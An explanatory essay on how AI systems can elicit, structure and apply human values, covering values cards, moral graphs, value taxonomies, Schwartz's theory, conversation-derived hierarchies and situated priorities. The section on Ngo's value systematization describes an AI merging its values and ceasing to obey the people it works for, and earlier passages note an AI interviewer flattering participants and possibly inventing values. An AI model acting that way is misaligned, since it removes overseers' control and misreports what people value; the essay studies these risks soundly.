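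The AI in that study also tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. If an interviewer has the same bias, it will misread religious and conservative participants more often than others, and its designers may not notice. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that model bias could affect the stories they used to compare values. It could also affect the interview, since GPT-4 chose the questions, summarised the answers and wrote the card.

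Politeness may add to the problem. Participants were paid, and the chatbot thanked them for nearly everything they said. The woman in the transcript objected twice anyway, but a less determined person might have stopped at "Yes exactly". People who had adopted a false account of their own views, as some did in the choice blindness experiments, would have seen no reason to object.

### What AI interviewers do well

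An AI interviewer seems able to get people to talk. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview about asking for help with their studies, conducted by either a trained but non-expert human or an AI. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out roughly 65% more text. The study found no difference in how specific the answers were, but it was too small to rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

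These results came from a small model running on the university's own computers. On the first day it repeated questions and once wrote long passages unrelated to the interview, so the researchers discarded that day's AI interviews and revised the system. Only students interviewed by the AI used the button for skipping a question. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the platform used in the study, calls the findings promising but not evidence that AI can replace expert interviewers.

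That system's design suggests one way to limit leading questions. Researchers write the main questions in advance, and the AI can only rephrase them and ask follow-ups. In a values interview, they could require at least one follow-up about a case where following the proposed value would lead to a different choice than following the original slogan. But longer, more specific answers aren't necessarily truer. A student describing a missed deadline can remember what happened, whereas someone explaining why they value equality may be working out the reasons for the first time.

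More persistent questioning isn't always better either. In the LadderTeam tests, GPT-5.5 reached every correct answer in some conditions, but Aithal and colleagues found that it did so partly by asking aggressive, repetitive questions. A scripted respondent can't get tired or give in, but a real person asked "why?" for the fifth time may say whatever will end the interview.

### What would count as validation

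The simplest improvement would be to add decoys. After the interview, participants would see their own card beside three others on the same topic, all unlabelled, and pick the one that fitted them best. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. If people chose their own card only slightly more often than that, an endorsement rate of 89% or 95% would mostly show that the cards were easy to agree with. Some decoys should come from people on the same side of the issue, since a Christian participant could easily rule out a card written for an atheist.

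A harder test would use the card to predict something. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), participants played a role-playing game about privacy, and a language model used the results to build a profile of each person. A few days later, the participants answered ten yes-or-no questions about new situations, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café for a discount. The researchers then compared these answers with the model's predictions.

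Predictions from a values card should also be more accurate than predictions from the participant's first message. Otherwise the interview may have added nothing, or even lost information. Suppose the woman in the transcript had to say whether ChatGPT should help a Muslim user keep the Ramadan fast. Her card predicts yes, but her first message, in which she appeals to what Jesus would want, points towards no. Her later objections suggest she would have said no.

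Researchers could also interview the same people again a month later, with a different model as the interviewer and without showing them their first card. Klingefjord and colleagues already have a strict rule for deciding when two cards express the same value, and researchers could apply it to each person's two cards. Some people would have changed their minds, but if most people's two cards expressed different values, the cards would reflect the interviewer more than the person.

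People would also need to see what a model does with their card. The Institute points out that participants judged only the process, and expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike. In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues said they were training a model on a new, larger graph and did not yet know whether users would prefer that model.

Finally, an interviewer should be able to report that it found no deeper value. This would be easy to test with scripted respondents like those in LadderTeam. One script could describe a person who says "Buy local" only because their friends do, and another a believer for whom the commandment needs no further reason. A good interviewer would write no card about livelihoods or pollution for the first person, and would record the commandment itself for the second. If it instead gave the first person a card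 about struggling farmers, a completion rate of 97% would be a reason to trust it less, since some of the values it recorded might be invented.

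## How can values at different levels of abstraction be represented together?

One interview might produce the commandment "Do not kill", another a values card about calming down before making a decision, and a third the single word "fairness". A system that must act on all three has to store them in one structure. Most researchers choose a hierarchy, with general values at the top and specific ones below. But people mean different things when they call one value "higher" than another.

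### What "higher" can mean

Suppose a hospital wants its software to respect patients' autonomy. Its staff also care about informed consent, which means that patients agree to a treatment after hearing what it involves. Almost everyone would put autonomy above consent, but "above" could mean any of three relations.

Consent to medical treatment may be one kind of autonomy, alongside deciding what to study or how to organise one's work. Whatever respects a patient's consent then also respects autonomy. But a system can't conclude that a woman who cares deeply about consent in hospitals values autonomy in general, since she may not mind at all if schools choose their pupils' lessons.

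The hospital may also ask for consent for the sake of autonomy. The conversation and the signed form are then means, and their worth depends on whether they leave the patient in control. If the form is thirty pages long and nobody reads it, the hospital could replace it with a short video without reducing patients' control. The form may also protect the hospital from lawsuits, so consent belongs under two headings in this hierarchy. Someone who values autonomy because they think patients recover better when they choose for themselves would put health above it, although autonomy isn't a kind of health.

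The hospital's consent rule may instead be a specification of autonomy. In that case, following the rule is what respecting autonomy consists of in that hospital, rather than a way of bringing it about. "Respect autonomy" leaves open who has to agree to what, and the rule "Don't operate on a competent adult without their informed agreement" settles part of that. Another hospital could specify the same value differently, for example by letting patients hand the decision to a relative.

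Suppose a patient doesn't want to hear about the risks and asks her daughter to decide. If the system has recorded consent as a kind of autonomy, it can detect that this kind is missing, but not whether letting her daughter decide makes up for it. If it has recorded consent as a means to autonomy, there is a reason to skip the talk about risks, which she has freely declined. If it has recorded the rule as a specification, someone has to decide whether to enforce the rule or add an exception. A system that had stored only an arrow from "autonomy" to "consent" would have no basis for choosing between these responses.

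### From a word to something a computer can check

Osman and d'Inverno (2024) define the arrow formally in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*. Their value taxonomy is a network V = (N, E, I), where N is a set of nodes, E is a set of links from more general nodes to more specific ones, and I gives each node an importance or leaves it undefined. In their examples, importance runs from −1, for a value someone opposes, to 1. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness", and others are properties, which are conditions a computer can check. Properties can't have nodes below them. A node can have several parents, so "equal treatment" can come under both equality and social justice, but no path of links can lead back to its starting node.

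The main example comes from uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who kept asking for help and never offered it. That meaning didn't suit a group of volunteers supporting older people, because the older people mostly ask for help and seldom offer it. For this group, fairness meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy keeps both meanings under "fairness", and each community decides how important each one is.

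Osman and d'Inverno then score how well a community's behaviour fits its values:

alignment = Σ (importance of property × degree to which behaviour satisfies it) / number of properties

Suppose a community gives balanced requests an importance of 1 and an even workload 0.5. Its incentives to volunteer work only moderately, so it satisfies the first property to degree 0.5, but its rules spread the work well, so it satisfies the second to degree 0.9. Its score is

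(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

This number is hard to interpret because even a community that satisfied both properties completely would score only 0.75. The formula divides by the number of properties, not by their total importance. Dividing by total importance would give 0.63 in this example and 1 for complete satisfaction. The published formula can still show which of two policies fits one community's values better, but it is a poor way to compare communities with different weights.

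The taxonomy also requires a general value's importance to equal the average importance of the values directly below it. Osman and d'Inverno argue that a parent value's importance should fall within the range of its children's. Their longer paper, *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (2024), gives an algorithm that uses the averaging rule to fill in weights nobody has supplied. Suppose fairness has two values directly below it, an even workload and reciprocity. If a volunteer rates fairness 0.6 and an even workload 0.9, the algorithm gives reciprocity 0.3, which makes the average 0.6.

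The rule doesn't fit some ordinary people, because someone can care a lot about fairness and very little about one form of it. If the volunteer rated fairness 0.9 and an even workload 0.2, reciprocity would need an importance of 1.6, which is off the scale.

Averages are even less suitable for means and ends. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, a means gets its worth from the outcomes it affects, so importance passes down from autonomy to the consent form. Averaging would also pass importance upward, so adding a trivial form to the taxonomy would make autonomy less important. Osman and d'Inverno intend their links to mean only "more general than", but people who build such a taxonomy by hand may easily put a form under the value it serves, and the software could not detect the mistake.

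In work with a hospital in Barcelona, three doctors agreed that justice came first there, followed by avoiding harm, autonomy and beneficence (doing good for the patient), in that order. This ranking doesn't settle how much weight a consent form should get relative to a fair waiting list, because the form might contribute only a little to autonomy, while the list might be most of what justice means in that hospital.

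### Norms between values and designs

Engineers often have to turn an abstract value like "autonomy" into a product. Delft Design for Values (2018) describes a method for this called the values hierarchy, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed. It has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. One of his examples is housing for chickens. A designer might start with the value of animal welfare, move to the norm that hens need room to move around, and then set a minimum floor area per hen as a design requirement.

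Van de Poel's hierarchy uses two of the three relations. From the top down, each layer specifies the one above it, and from the bottom up, each requirement is there for the sake of a norm and each norm for the sake of a value. This helps people argue about a design, because anyone who objects to the floor area requirement can ask what it is for and whether something else would serve that purpose better.

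IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farming technology, applies the method to autonomy. One possible norm is not to steer users' decisions, and one possible requirement is to show them every option with its pros and cons. The guide points out that these steps are translations, not deductions. A hospital could therefore accept the value and the norm but still reject a consent screen that lists twenty treatments, because a frightened patient might find it harder to choose from twenty than from three.

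In slides on the website of KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel also distinguishes specification from conceptualisation, which is clarifying what a value means in general. A philosopher with no experience of hospitals can do much of the conceptualising, but specifying takes someone who knows how patients and staff behave on the ward.

### A circle of conflicts

Schwartz's theory places its ten basic values in broader groups but has no checkable properties below them. Its main structure is a circle of values, which *Schwartz Value Theory* summarizes as two oppositions. Self-enhancement (power, achievement and hedonism) conflicts with self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism), and openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) conflicts with conservation (tradition, conformity and security). Schwartz (2022) also considers conflicts between specific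 values, such as power and universalism, to be near-universal.

The circle is most useful for predicting where conflict will arise. Patients' freedom to choose belongs to self-direction, so a hospital that promotes it should expect resistance from people who care most about safety and established procedure. But the circle only predicts what people tend to care about and doesn't define any of the values, so the hospital can't use it to check whether its consent form serves self-direction or only appears to.

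### Three ways to be honest

All these structures work best if each label stands for one value, but often it doesn't. For example, the three ways of being honest from Klingefjord's talk are separate values cards in the paper by Klingefjord and colleagues. "Epistemic Humility" is about evidence. "Honest Exchange" is about being misunderstood, and also includes giving the other person openings to share what they know. "Embodied Authenticity" is about whether the words feel right, and includes looking for chances to speak from the heart even when it is risky.

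Three surgeons, each following one of these cards, might describe the same operation to a patient differently. The one who values epistemic humility would give the success rate and add that it comes from a small study. The one who values honest exchange would notice that the patient has taken "low risk" to mean no risk, and correct this. The one who values embodied authenticity would say she wouldn't want her own mother to have the operation. If that feeling came from one bad case years ago, the first surgeon would think it misleading to share the feeling without mentioning the case. All three are being honest, but the patient might consent after one conversation and refuse after another.

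The word "honesty" is still worth keeping because it lets people find the cards and see what they have in common. But if a system has only a score of 0.9 for how much honesty matters to a hospital, it can't determine which surgeon to imitate.

The links in the moral graph that Klingefjord and colleagues build from such cards show which card is wiser in a given context, not which is more general. One card is wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context. For example, a surgeon might decide that Honest Exchange already includes what was good about speaking from the heart, and stop choosing by Embodied Authenticity when she talks to patients, though neither card is more abstract. A system that treated "wiser" as "more general" would therefore draw the wrong conclusions from the graph.

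### Hierarchies built from conversations

Researchers can also build a hierarchy from what people and machines say. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic did this with 308,210 conversations between users and the company's chatbot, Claude. The sample excluded mostly factual conversations. For each conversation, a language model listed the values that Claude's replies expressed and the values that users stated outright. The lists contained 3,307 distinct AI values and 2,483 distinct human values.

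The researchers then organised the AI values into a hierarchy. A program grouped labels with similar meanings, a language model named the groups, and the process repeated at the next level up. This reduced 3,307 labels to 266 groups, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values. The lower levels keep distinctions that a short list would lose, such as those between patient, learner, team and personal autonomy. The researchers had told the program to produce four levels with five groups at the top, so the result isn't evidence that there are five basic types of value.

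Much of the detail was lost before the grouping began, because Huang and colleagues instructed the model to summarise each value in one to four words. In their example, a user choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground for a family reunion wants everyone to come and wants the reunion to strengthen the family's bonds. The model should extract "family bonds". The researchers avoided guessing at unstated values, partly to protect users' privacy. But the label also omits the user's stated wish that everyone come, which may be the best reason to choose the campground if some relatives can't afford the resort.

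Short labels can also merge values that have little in common. "Authenticity" was the most common human value, at 3.8% of conversations. It came up most when users were writing marketing content, writing fiction or preparing career materials. Many of these users probably wanted a text to sound genuine, which is very different from wanting to live in a way that is true to oneself. The hierarchy of AI values groups authenticity with personal growth and autonomy as a path to individual fulfilment, which fits the second meaning better than the first.

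Human reviewers checked whether the model's labels for 80 conversations covered the values they would have named themselves. They agreed with 98.8% of its results for AI values and 93.8% for human values. This suggests that the model usually found the right topic, but two users with the same label could still have meant different things by it.

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole text and sorts it into existing hierarchies: Schwartz's values, the moral foundations of another psychological theory, a philosopher's list of duties and a list of rights. Seven language models vote on which branch a text belongs to, one level at a time. A branch wins if at least five models choose it or if it leads by two votes. Otherwise the models vote again with "neutral" as an extra option, and people decide any cases still unresolved.

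If "neutral" wins, the text stops there, and its label is the path it has followed so far. This suits slogans, because "Freedom!" can keep a general label until there is evidence for a narrower one. A method that always requires a specific value would force a guess.

Kim and colleagues then trained a model called HIVES to convert texts into points in a space, so that texts that share more of their path lie closer together. To connect the four theories, they added 274 anchors, ideas that recur across the collections of texts. They warn that models which ignore hierarchy fail to distinguish values such as fairness and equality. HIVES matched the order of similarity in the hierarchies over 20% better than two earlier models. This result shows that HIVES learned the hierarchies, but the labels came mostly from votes by language models, so it doesn't show that the writers would have put their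 own words in the same place. Distance also can't replace the three relations. A consent form could lie close to both autonomy and legal protection, and the space wouldn't show which of them it is for.

### Do broad groups help to find specific values?

If a hierarchy of values is accurate, it should make specific values easier to recognise. If a sentence is known to be about self-transcendence, for instance, a program has fewer values to choose from. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested this on 74,231 English sentences that annotators had labelled using 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's theory. The 19 values form eight broad, overlapping groups.

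One set of programs predicted the specific values directly. Another set first predicted which broad groups of values a sentence expressed, then used that result as a gate, ruling out every specific value that depended on a group it hadn't found. The scores below are for the best program of each type. Each score combines the share of the program's labels that were correct with the share of the true labels it found. A perfect score is 1, and rare values count as much as common ones.

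| Values in this group | Direct | With gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | 0.286 | 0.271 |
| Self-protection | 0.321 | 0.306 |
| Social focus | 0.330 | 0.326 |
| Personal focus | 0.305 | 0.287 |
| Openness to change | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| Conservation | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.302 | 0.307 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.338 | 0.320 |

The direct programs did better for seven of the eight groups, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. All the differences were below 0.02, and Yeste and Rosso advise caution about gaps that small because they trained each program only once. The safest conclusion is that the gate didn't help.

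A gate can remove correct answers but cannot add them. If a program would recognise benevolence in 60 of the 100 sentences that express it, and the gate lets through 80% of those 60, the program finds only 48. The gate might make up for this by removing wrong answers, but the broad groups were also hard to detect. The best score was 0.58 even for growth and self-protection, the easiest pair of opposites.

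A different gate first filtered out sentences that it classified as expressing no value. On the validation sentences that passed, the score for growth and self-protection rose from 0.58 to 0.77. This result was misleading because it left out the sentences that the gate had wrongly rejected. On the full test set, where such sentences also counted, the score was 0.58, the same as without the gate. Combining several programs helped more, raising the score for the growth values from 0.286 to 0.303.

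These programs were small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card, and much larger models might do better with or without a gate. Yeste and Rosso also tested only all-or-nothing gates, so a broad group could still be useful as a hint that makes some values more likely without excluding the rest. A system that learns from speech should therefore be able to record "wants her neighbours to keep their farms" without first deciding whether that is benevolence or security.

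### Losing content on the way up

When a system records people's values in more general terms, people who disagree can appear to hold the same values, as Nadia and Paul would if the system recorded only "Every Life is Precious".

Numbers can hide disagreement in the same way. Suppose a taxonomy scores fairness by averaging the importance of two values below it, balanced requests and an even workload. One uHelp member gives balanced requests 1 and an even workload 0, and another does the reverse. Both get 0.5 for fairness at the top level, even though they would vote against each other on whether the app should limit how often people can ask for help.

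### Too many ways down

Moving from an abstract value to a specific one is difficult because several specifications fit the same value. Beauchamp (2003), in *The Nature of Applied Ethics*, describes a gap between principles such as "One ought to respect the autonomy of others" and decisions in particular cases. People seem to need something else to fill the gap, such as clear examples of right action, facts about the situation or experience of how an organisation works. The principle contains none of these, so two hospitals could start from the same principle and reasonably adopt different rules.

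*Principlism, uncodifiability, and the problem of specification* defends the stronger claim that nobody can fully state how moral properties depend on non-moral ones. If so, no finite list of checkable properties will capture autonomy, and the lowest level of a taxonomy will always be provisional. Osman and d'Inverno could accept this, since they expect people to keep adding properties as they learn from experience.

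In their example, the app first compares how often members ask for help with how often they are chosen to give it. Some members volunteer often but are never chosen, so the app stops them from asking for help. The community could then count offers instead. That would fix this problem, but a member could offer help only at hours when nobody needs it.

Their paper also contains an accidental example, because the formula for the property contradicts its description in words. The description requires members not to ask for more help than they offer. The formula divides requests by offers and counts the property as satisfied when the result is greater than 1, which is when a member asks for more than they offer. An app that followed the formula would reward the people the single mothers wanted to avoid. Readers can spot the mistake because the paper gives the description next to the formula. If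 a system kept only the checkable property, nobody could compare it with the intended meaning, which is a strong reason to store people's own sentences at every level.

### When abstraction changes the value

A more general value can also replace the ones it was meant to summarise. Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes how an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The agent has to balance simplicity against preserving its existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism. Someone with many separate worries about damage to nature may come to think of themselves as an environmentalist and still keep nearly all of those concerns. Utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare, go much further towards simplicity and have to endorse some conclusions that most people find hard to accept.

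Ngo gives the example of someone who values honesty for its own sake. They become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only because it usually has good results, and begin to lie whenever lying is useful. Their hierarchy of values might look the same before and after, with "honesty" under "welfare", but the relation between the two has changed because honesty is now only a means to welfare.

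Ngo's main worry is that this could happen to AI systems. A system that had learned to value both obedience and human morality might combine them into the single value of doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting, and then stop obeying the people it works for. Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls concretization. If an AI values acquiring resources but its later training involves only money, it may end up valuing just money. Similarly, hospital staff who deal with consent only as paperwork could come to care only about the signature. Ngo acknowledges that the idea of systematization is very speculative.

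A commenter on the post objects that moving to a higher level needn't change anything. Someone who loves Alice and Bob may decide that improving the whole economy is the best way to help them, but the economy is still a means, and the person loves Alice and Bob as much as before. The commenter thinks that if people do shift towards the broader goal, it is because they forget which value came first.

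Ngo replies that the lower-level values are often too vague to remain unchanged. Before Darwin, people had a rough idea that living things fit their environments, and the theory of evolution changed what that idea meant. Similarly, a person's moral rules may not determine what counts as lying or what to do when two rules clash. A broader value can answer these questions, but may change what the rules mean.

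Both of them seem right about different cases, and a system could tell which kind it has by asking about a decision. Suppose it has filed a surgeon's honesty under "care for patients". It could ask her whether she would lie to comfort a dying man who asks if his son is on the way, when the son has refused to come. If she wouldn't, then for her honesty is more than a means of caring for patients, and the system should correct the link. If she would, the link may be right, or the new heading may have changed her mind, as a friend's talk of cholesterol changed the overeater's in Taylor's example. To help tell which, the system could look at what she said about lying before it suggested the heading.

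Sometimes she has no earlier view to check. She may never have considered whether prescribing a harmless placebo counts as lying, and thinking of honesty as part of care might lead her to decide that it doesn't. That answer adds to her values without contradicting anything she believed. The system should record it as something she worked out with its help, so that she can withdraw it later without also giving up honesty.

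## How can a system tell when a value applies and which one gives way?

When the shopper who says "Buy local" needs a foreign medicine for her child, an assistant should order it, either because her value doesn't apply to medicine or because it gives way to the child's health. If the value doesn't apply, she can use any pharmacy, but if it only gives way, she still has a reason to order the medicine through a local pharmacist.

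The assistant couldn't tell which reason is right from knowing that she ranks health above her neighbours' livelihoods. That ranking also wouldn't help much with cough sweets, where health is barely at stake. General values leave many decisions like these open, partly because a value can guide people only once they see the situation as one where it applies.

### Seeing a situation as a case of a value

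In psychology, an instantiation of a value is a concrete act or situation that someone sees as a case of that value. Maio, Hahn and colleagues, in *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (2009), tested whether thinking about a particular instantiation affects how people then apply the value. Ninety psychology students in Cardiff wrote for seven minutes. One group gave reasons why equality matters when a company chooses between a man and a woman for a senior job, a typical case of equality. Another group did the same for a right-handed and a left-handed candidate, an atypical case. A control group explained why they liked their favourite drink.

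All the students then rated how important equality was to them and moved on to what looked like an unrelated study. They divided points between their own randomly assigned team and another team, and would earn more by giving their own team more. On a scale where 0 is an equal split and 72 is the most they could favour their own team, the students who had thought about men and women averaged 34. Those who had thought about handedness averaged 54, and the control group averaged 55.

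The three groups' ratings of equality did not differ significantly. When the researchers asked 20 other students, nearly all found both kinds of discrimination unacceptable. So asking these students how much they valued equality, or whether it covered left-handers, would not have shown a system how differently they were about to behave.

In a second experiment, 60 school students only had to read a story. In one version, women in heels struggled on cobblestones while presenting to an interview panel. In the other, left-handers had to keep walking around the screen. Scores averaged 13 after the first story, 30 after the second and 43 in a control group. Each group had only about 20 people, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, and both experiments measured only a points game. Still, the results are a reason for an interviewing system to vary its examples, since a single textbook case might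 change how a person applies the value afterwards.

Beliefs about an act can reverse what a value leads people to do. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, give the example of electric cars. Someone who cares about nature will favour them if they believe the cars are better for the environment and dislike them if they believe the cars are worse.

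To test this, the researchers measured the values of 1,724 people online and described three choices to them. Some read a description that made the choice seem to serve a particular value, some read one that made it seem to work against that value, and the rest read a neutral one. The table shows how much people's attitude to the choice changed, on a seven-point scale, with each extra point of importance they gave the value.

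| Choice | Value | Serves the value | Works against it | Neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring an immigrant IT worker | Equality and justice | +0.46 | −0.32 | +0.30 |
| Sharing a ride with a stranger | Personal safety | +0.22 | −0.28 | −0.31 |
| Taking a training course | Following rules | +0.16 | −0.08 | +0.16 |

In the first choice, people who cared more about justice were keener to hire a man who had suffered discrimination, and less keen when they read that a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment. The accusation is new information about the man, so it changed more than how people saw the same facts. Ponizovskiy and colleagues reply that the act itself stayed the same and that people in real life also hear different things about the same act. The neutral ride is perhaps better evidence, because people who cared more about safety already liked the idea less,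 though nobody had told them that the driver was dangerous.

A system needs to store a person's beliefs separately from their values. A shopper who worries about pollution may buy a local tomato grown in a heated greenhouse because she believes that local food always pollutes less. If the system has data on the greenhouse's fuel use but no record of her belief, it may infer from the purchase that she doesn't care about pollution. If it has recorded the belief, it can show her the fuel data and let her choose again.

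### Questionnaires and concrete priorities

A situated priority is a person's ranking of values for one concrete situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset called Re3Culture, which contains thousands of these rankings. More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore took part. Each filled in two value questionnaires, one measuring Schwartz's ten basic values. Together they also wrote over 20,000 principles about how people should behave, on topics such as family and work.

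The participants then answered more than 6,000 questions about concrete situations. They chose questions that they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to get a different answer elsewhere. For each question, they picked the relevant values from a list, ranked them, and wrote an answer guided by the ranking. They did this once based on their own views and once based on what they thought their community expected.

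When a question involved two values, such as security and achievement, a person's answers to the Schwartz questionnaire correctly predicted which one they would rank higher about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on the answers of people with very different values were worse, so a person's own answers did contain some information about their priorities.

Priorities also changed with the topic. In questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity averaged 0.201 of the total emphasis and self-direction 0.153. In questions about personal life choices, conformity fell to 0.115 and self-direction rose to 0.361. This may be partly because legal questions make anyone think of rules, but a system with one fixed ranking would still get one of the two topics wrong.

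The 53% figure depends on a step that could have introduced errors. Participants ranked values in ordinary words, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 match each one to exactly one of Schwartz's ten values. "Caring for ageing parents", for example, could be benevolence, tradition or conformity, and choosing only one could make a person seem to contradict their questionnaire when they hadn't. Yao and colleagues describe the instructions they gave the model but not how often people would agree with its choices.

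By a rough calculation, if the labelling made half of the comparisons random and left the rest intact, the questionnaires' true accuracy would be 56%. For a true accuracy of 70%, the labelling would have had to make 85% of them random, which seems unlikely. Systematic errors, such as always labelling family duties as tradition, could distort the result more than this calculation allows for. It would help to have people label a few hundred of the values and repeat the analysis.

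Even a perfect questionnaire might do poorly on this test. If a question is about an ageing parent, nearly everyone may put benevolence first, including people who rate it low in general. Their questionnaire answers could still predict how they differ from others on that question, so a fairer test would compare people who answer the same question. A system might reasonably start from what most people prioritise on a question, then adjust for the person's general values.

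### Answers and choices say little about priorities

Re3Culture also includes people who reach the same conclusion from different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared about whether people can verify what they read, and the second about public safety and social order. They would probably disagree about a true report that might start a panic. The researchers searched for pairs like this, so the example doesn't show how common they are.

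People's choices between AI replies are no easier to interpret. In PRISM, people chose between replies from AI models and explained their choices. Yao and colleagues looked only at the conversations about values or controversial subjects. A language model classified 11.4% of the explanations as mentioning agreement with the person's values, 55.7% as mentioning helpfulness and 29.5% as mentioning factual accuracy.

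People mentioned values most often when the values in the two replies differed moderately. Values appeared in 5.7% of explanations when the replies were most alike in values and in 10.4% when they differed most. Values probably influence more than 11.4% of choices, because people may call a reply helpful when it fits what they care about. But a system that learned values from these choices would mostly learn what people find useful.

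Asking people to rank their values seems to work better. A language model judged that 4.7% of participants' answers conflicted with the values they had ranked. When the researchers swapped each person's top two values, the figure rose only to 15.5%. Most answers were therefore compatible with either order, which suggests that a system often doesn't need to know which of two values comes first. It could ask only when the order would change what it does.

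Rankings were most alike between people from the same culture answering questions on the same topic, so what a system learns about one family decision may help with another. But culture is only a rough guide to a person. On the questionnaires, differences between groups within a culture, such as young and old, could be about as large as differences between cultures. AI models playing members of a culture varied less than real people and tended to match adults under 45 better than older ones.

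### Weights, specifications and defaults

The simplest way to make a value depend on the situation is to weight it differently in each one. Osman and d'Inverno do this for communities, whose taxonomies can give different weights to the same kind of fairness. The averages from Re3Culture show how this could work for topics. If a system used these averages as weights to choose between advice that fully serves conformity and advice that fully serves self-direction, it would pick conformity for a legal question (0.201 to 0.153) and self-direction for a question about someone's own life (0.361 to 0.115).

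Many questions belong to both topics. A man may ask whether to keep living with his partner in a flat whose lease allows only one tenant. If the system can't classify this with certainty, it can average the two sets of weights by how likely each topic is. With these numbers, it would advise him to follow the lease only if the probability that the question was a legal one were at least 84%, so the classification would decide the advice without his knowing.

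In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed an alternative, which is to specify a norm by adding details of who should do what, when, how or why. He thought that people often can't deduce an answer from conflicting norms, and that weighing the norms by intuition gives no reasons that anyone else could check. Every act that the narrower norm calls for must also be one that the original calls for, and the added details must be relevant to the original. "Buy food from local growers" is a specification of "Buy local", but "Buy local on Tuesdays" isn't unless the day is relevant, for example because there is a weekly market.

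For Richardson, a good specification fits well with the person's other commitments. The shopper might add "as long as nobody's health depends on something else" because she also cares about her child, and she could explain this to a neighbour who accused her of hypocrisy. She may already have weighed the two values to know which exception to add, as a critic could object, but she would at least have a rule that she and others can examine before the next case.

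Specification can also lose information. Once "Buy local" covers only food, it no longer gives the assistant a reason to use the pharmacist down the road. The shopper would need to add something like "and if the product has to come from abroad, buy it from a local shop". A system that stores only the narrower rule has no record that the original value applied but gave way, so it should keep the original value too.

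Nobody can list every exception to a rule in advance, so computer scientists use defaults, which are rules that hold unless there is evidence against them. Given "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", a program concludes that Tweety flies, but withdraws that conclusion if told that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, an assistant could buy local food by default and stop if it learned of an allergy or a safety recall.

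When two defaults conflict, the more specific one usually wins, so the rule that penguins don't fly overrides the rule that birds do. But sometimes neither is more specific. Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A cautious program concludes nothing about whether he was a pacifist. "Buy local" and "Spend less than forty dollars this week" conflict in the same way when buying the local stall's tomatoes would put the shopper over budget. An assistant using defaults can detect that they don't settle the choice, but it would have to get the answer from the shopper.

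### Letting people say which value is wiser

The moral graph uses people's judgements to decide such cases. It links two values cards when people agree that one is wiser than the other in a given context, which is a short phrase such as "when the user is in distress".

Klingefjord and colleagues consider one card wiser than another if it makes the other unnecessary, either by clarifying what mattered about the other or by balancing the other against something else that matters. In the case of the parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, participants judged "Igniting Curiosity" wiser than "Inspiring Discipline". The argument was that a parent who wants discipline really wants the child to achieve things and grow, and that curiosity can help with this more than discipline alone.

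Participants made these judgements by reading stories. GPT-4 grouped cards that might be wiser versions of one another and wrote about an imaginary person who moved from one to another. It first identified what both values were really about, and then what the person had come to understand. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser, or answered "not sure". If most readers agreed that the person had, the graph gained a link.

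The stories are a weak point, because GPT-4 wrote them to make the change look like progress. To test how far a convincing story sways people, the researchers could have GPT-4 write an equally good one about the opposite change, in which a parent tries curiosity and learns that his son first needs discipline. If separate groups of readers approved of both stories, the link would reflect GPT-4's writing more than anyone's values.

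### From links to a ranking

The researchers used PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, to find the winning card in each context. A page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. In the moral graph, each card passes its score to the cards that people judged wiser.

Suppose one participant judges card A wiser than card B, and another judges D wiser than A. A simple count of votes would leave A and D tied with one each. PageRank gives every card a small basic score and then adds what it receives through links. With three cards and the usual damping factor of 0.85, which sets how much of a score moves along the links, the basic score is 0.15 / 3, or 0.05. No card is wiser than D, so D's score is spread evenly over all three:

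B = 0.05 + 0.85 × D/3 ≈ 0.18

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × (B + D/3) ≈ 0.34

D = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A + D/3) ≈ 0.47

D comes first because it beat a card that had beaten another. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to finding the best person for an unusual job by asking everyone for a referral and then following the referrals. In principle, a few people with relevant experience could raise a value that most participants would never have thought of.

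There is some evidence that this happened. The researchers used a language model to find 60 interviews in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common card, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this card rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it is only one card in one scenario, and most of the 60 interviews led to other cards.

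PageRank scores also depend on which comparisons people happen to make, so a card can win partly because the system paired it with weak alternatives. Suppose the same graph contains another card, C, which people have judged wiser than three cards that have not been judged wiser than any other. C would then score about 0.30 and D about 0.21, even though nobody had compared C with D.

### What the trial's graph contained

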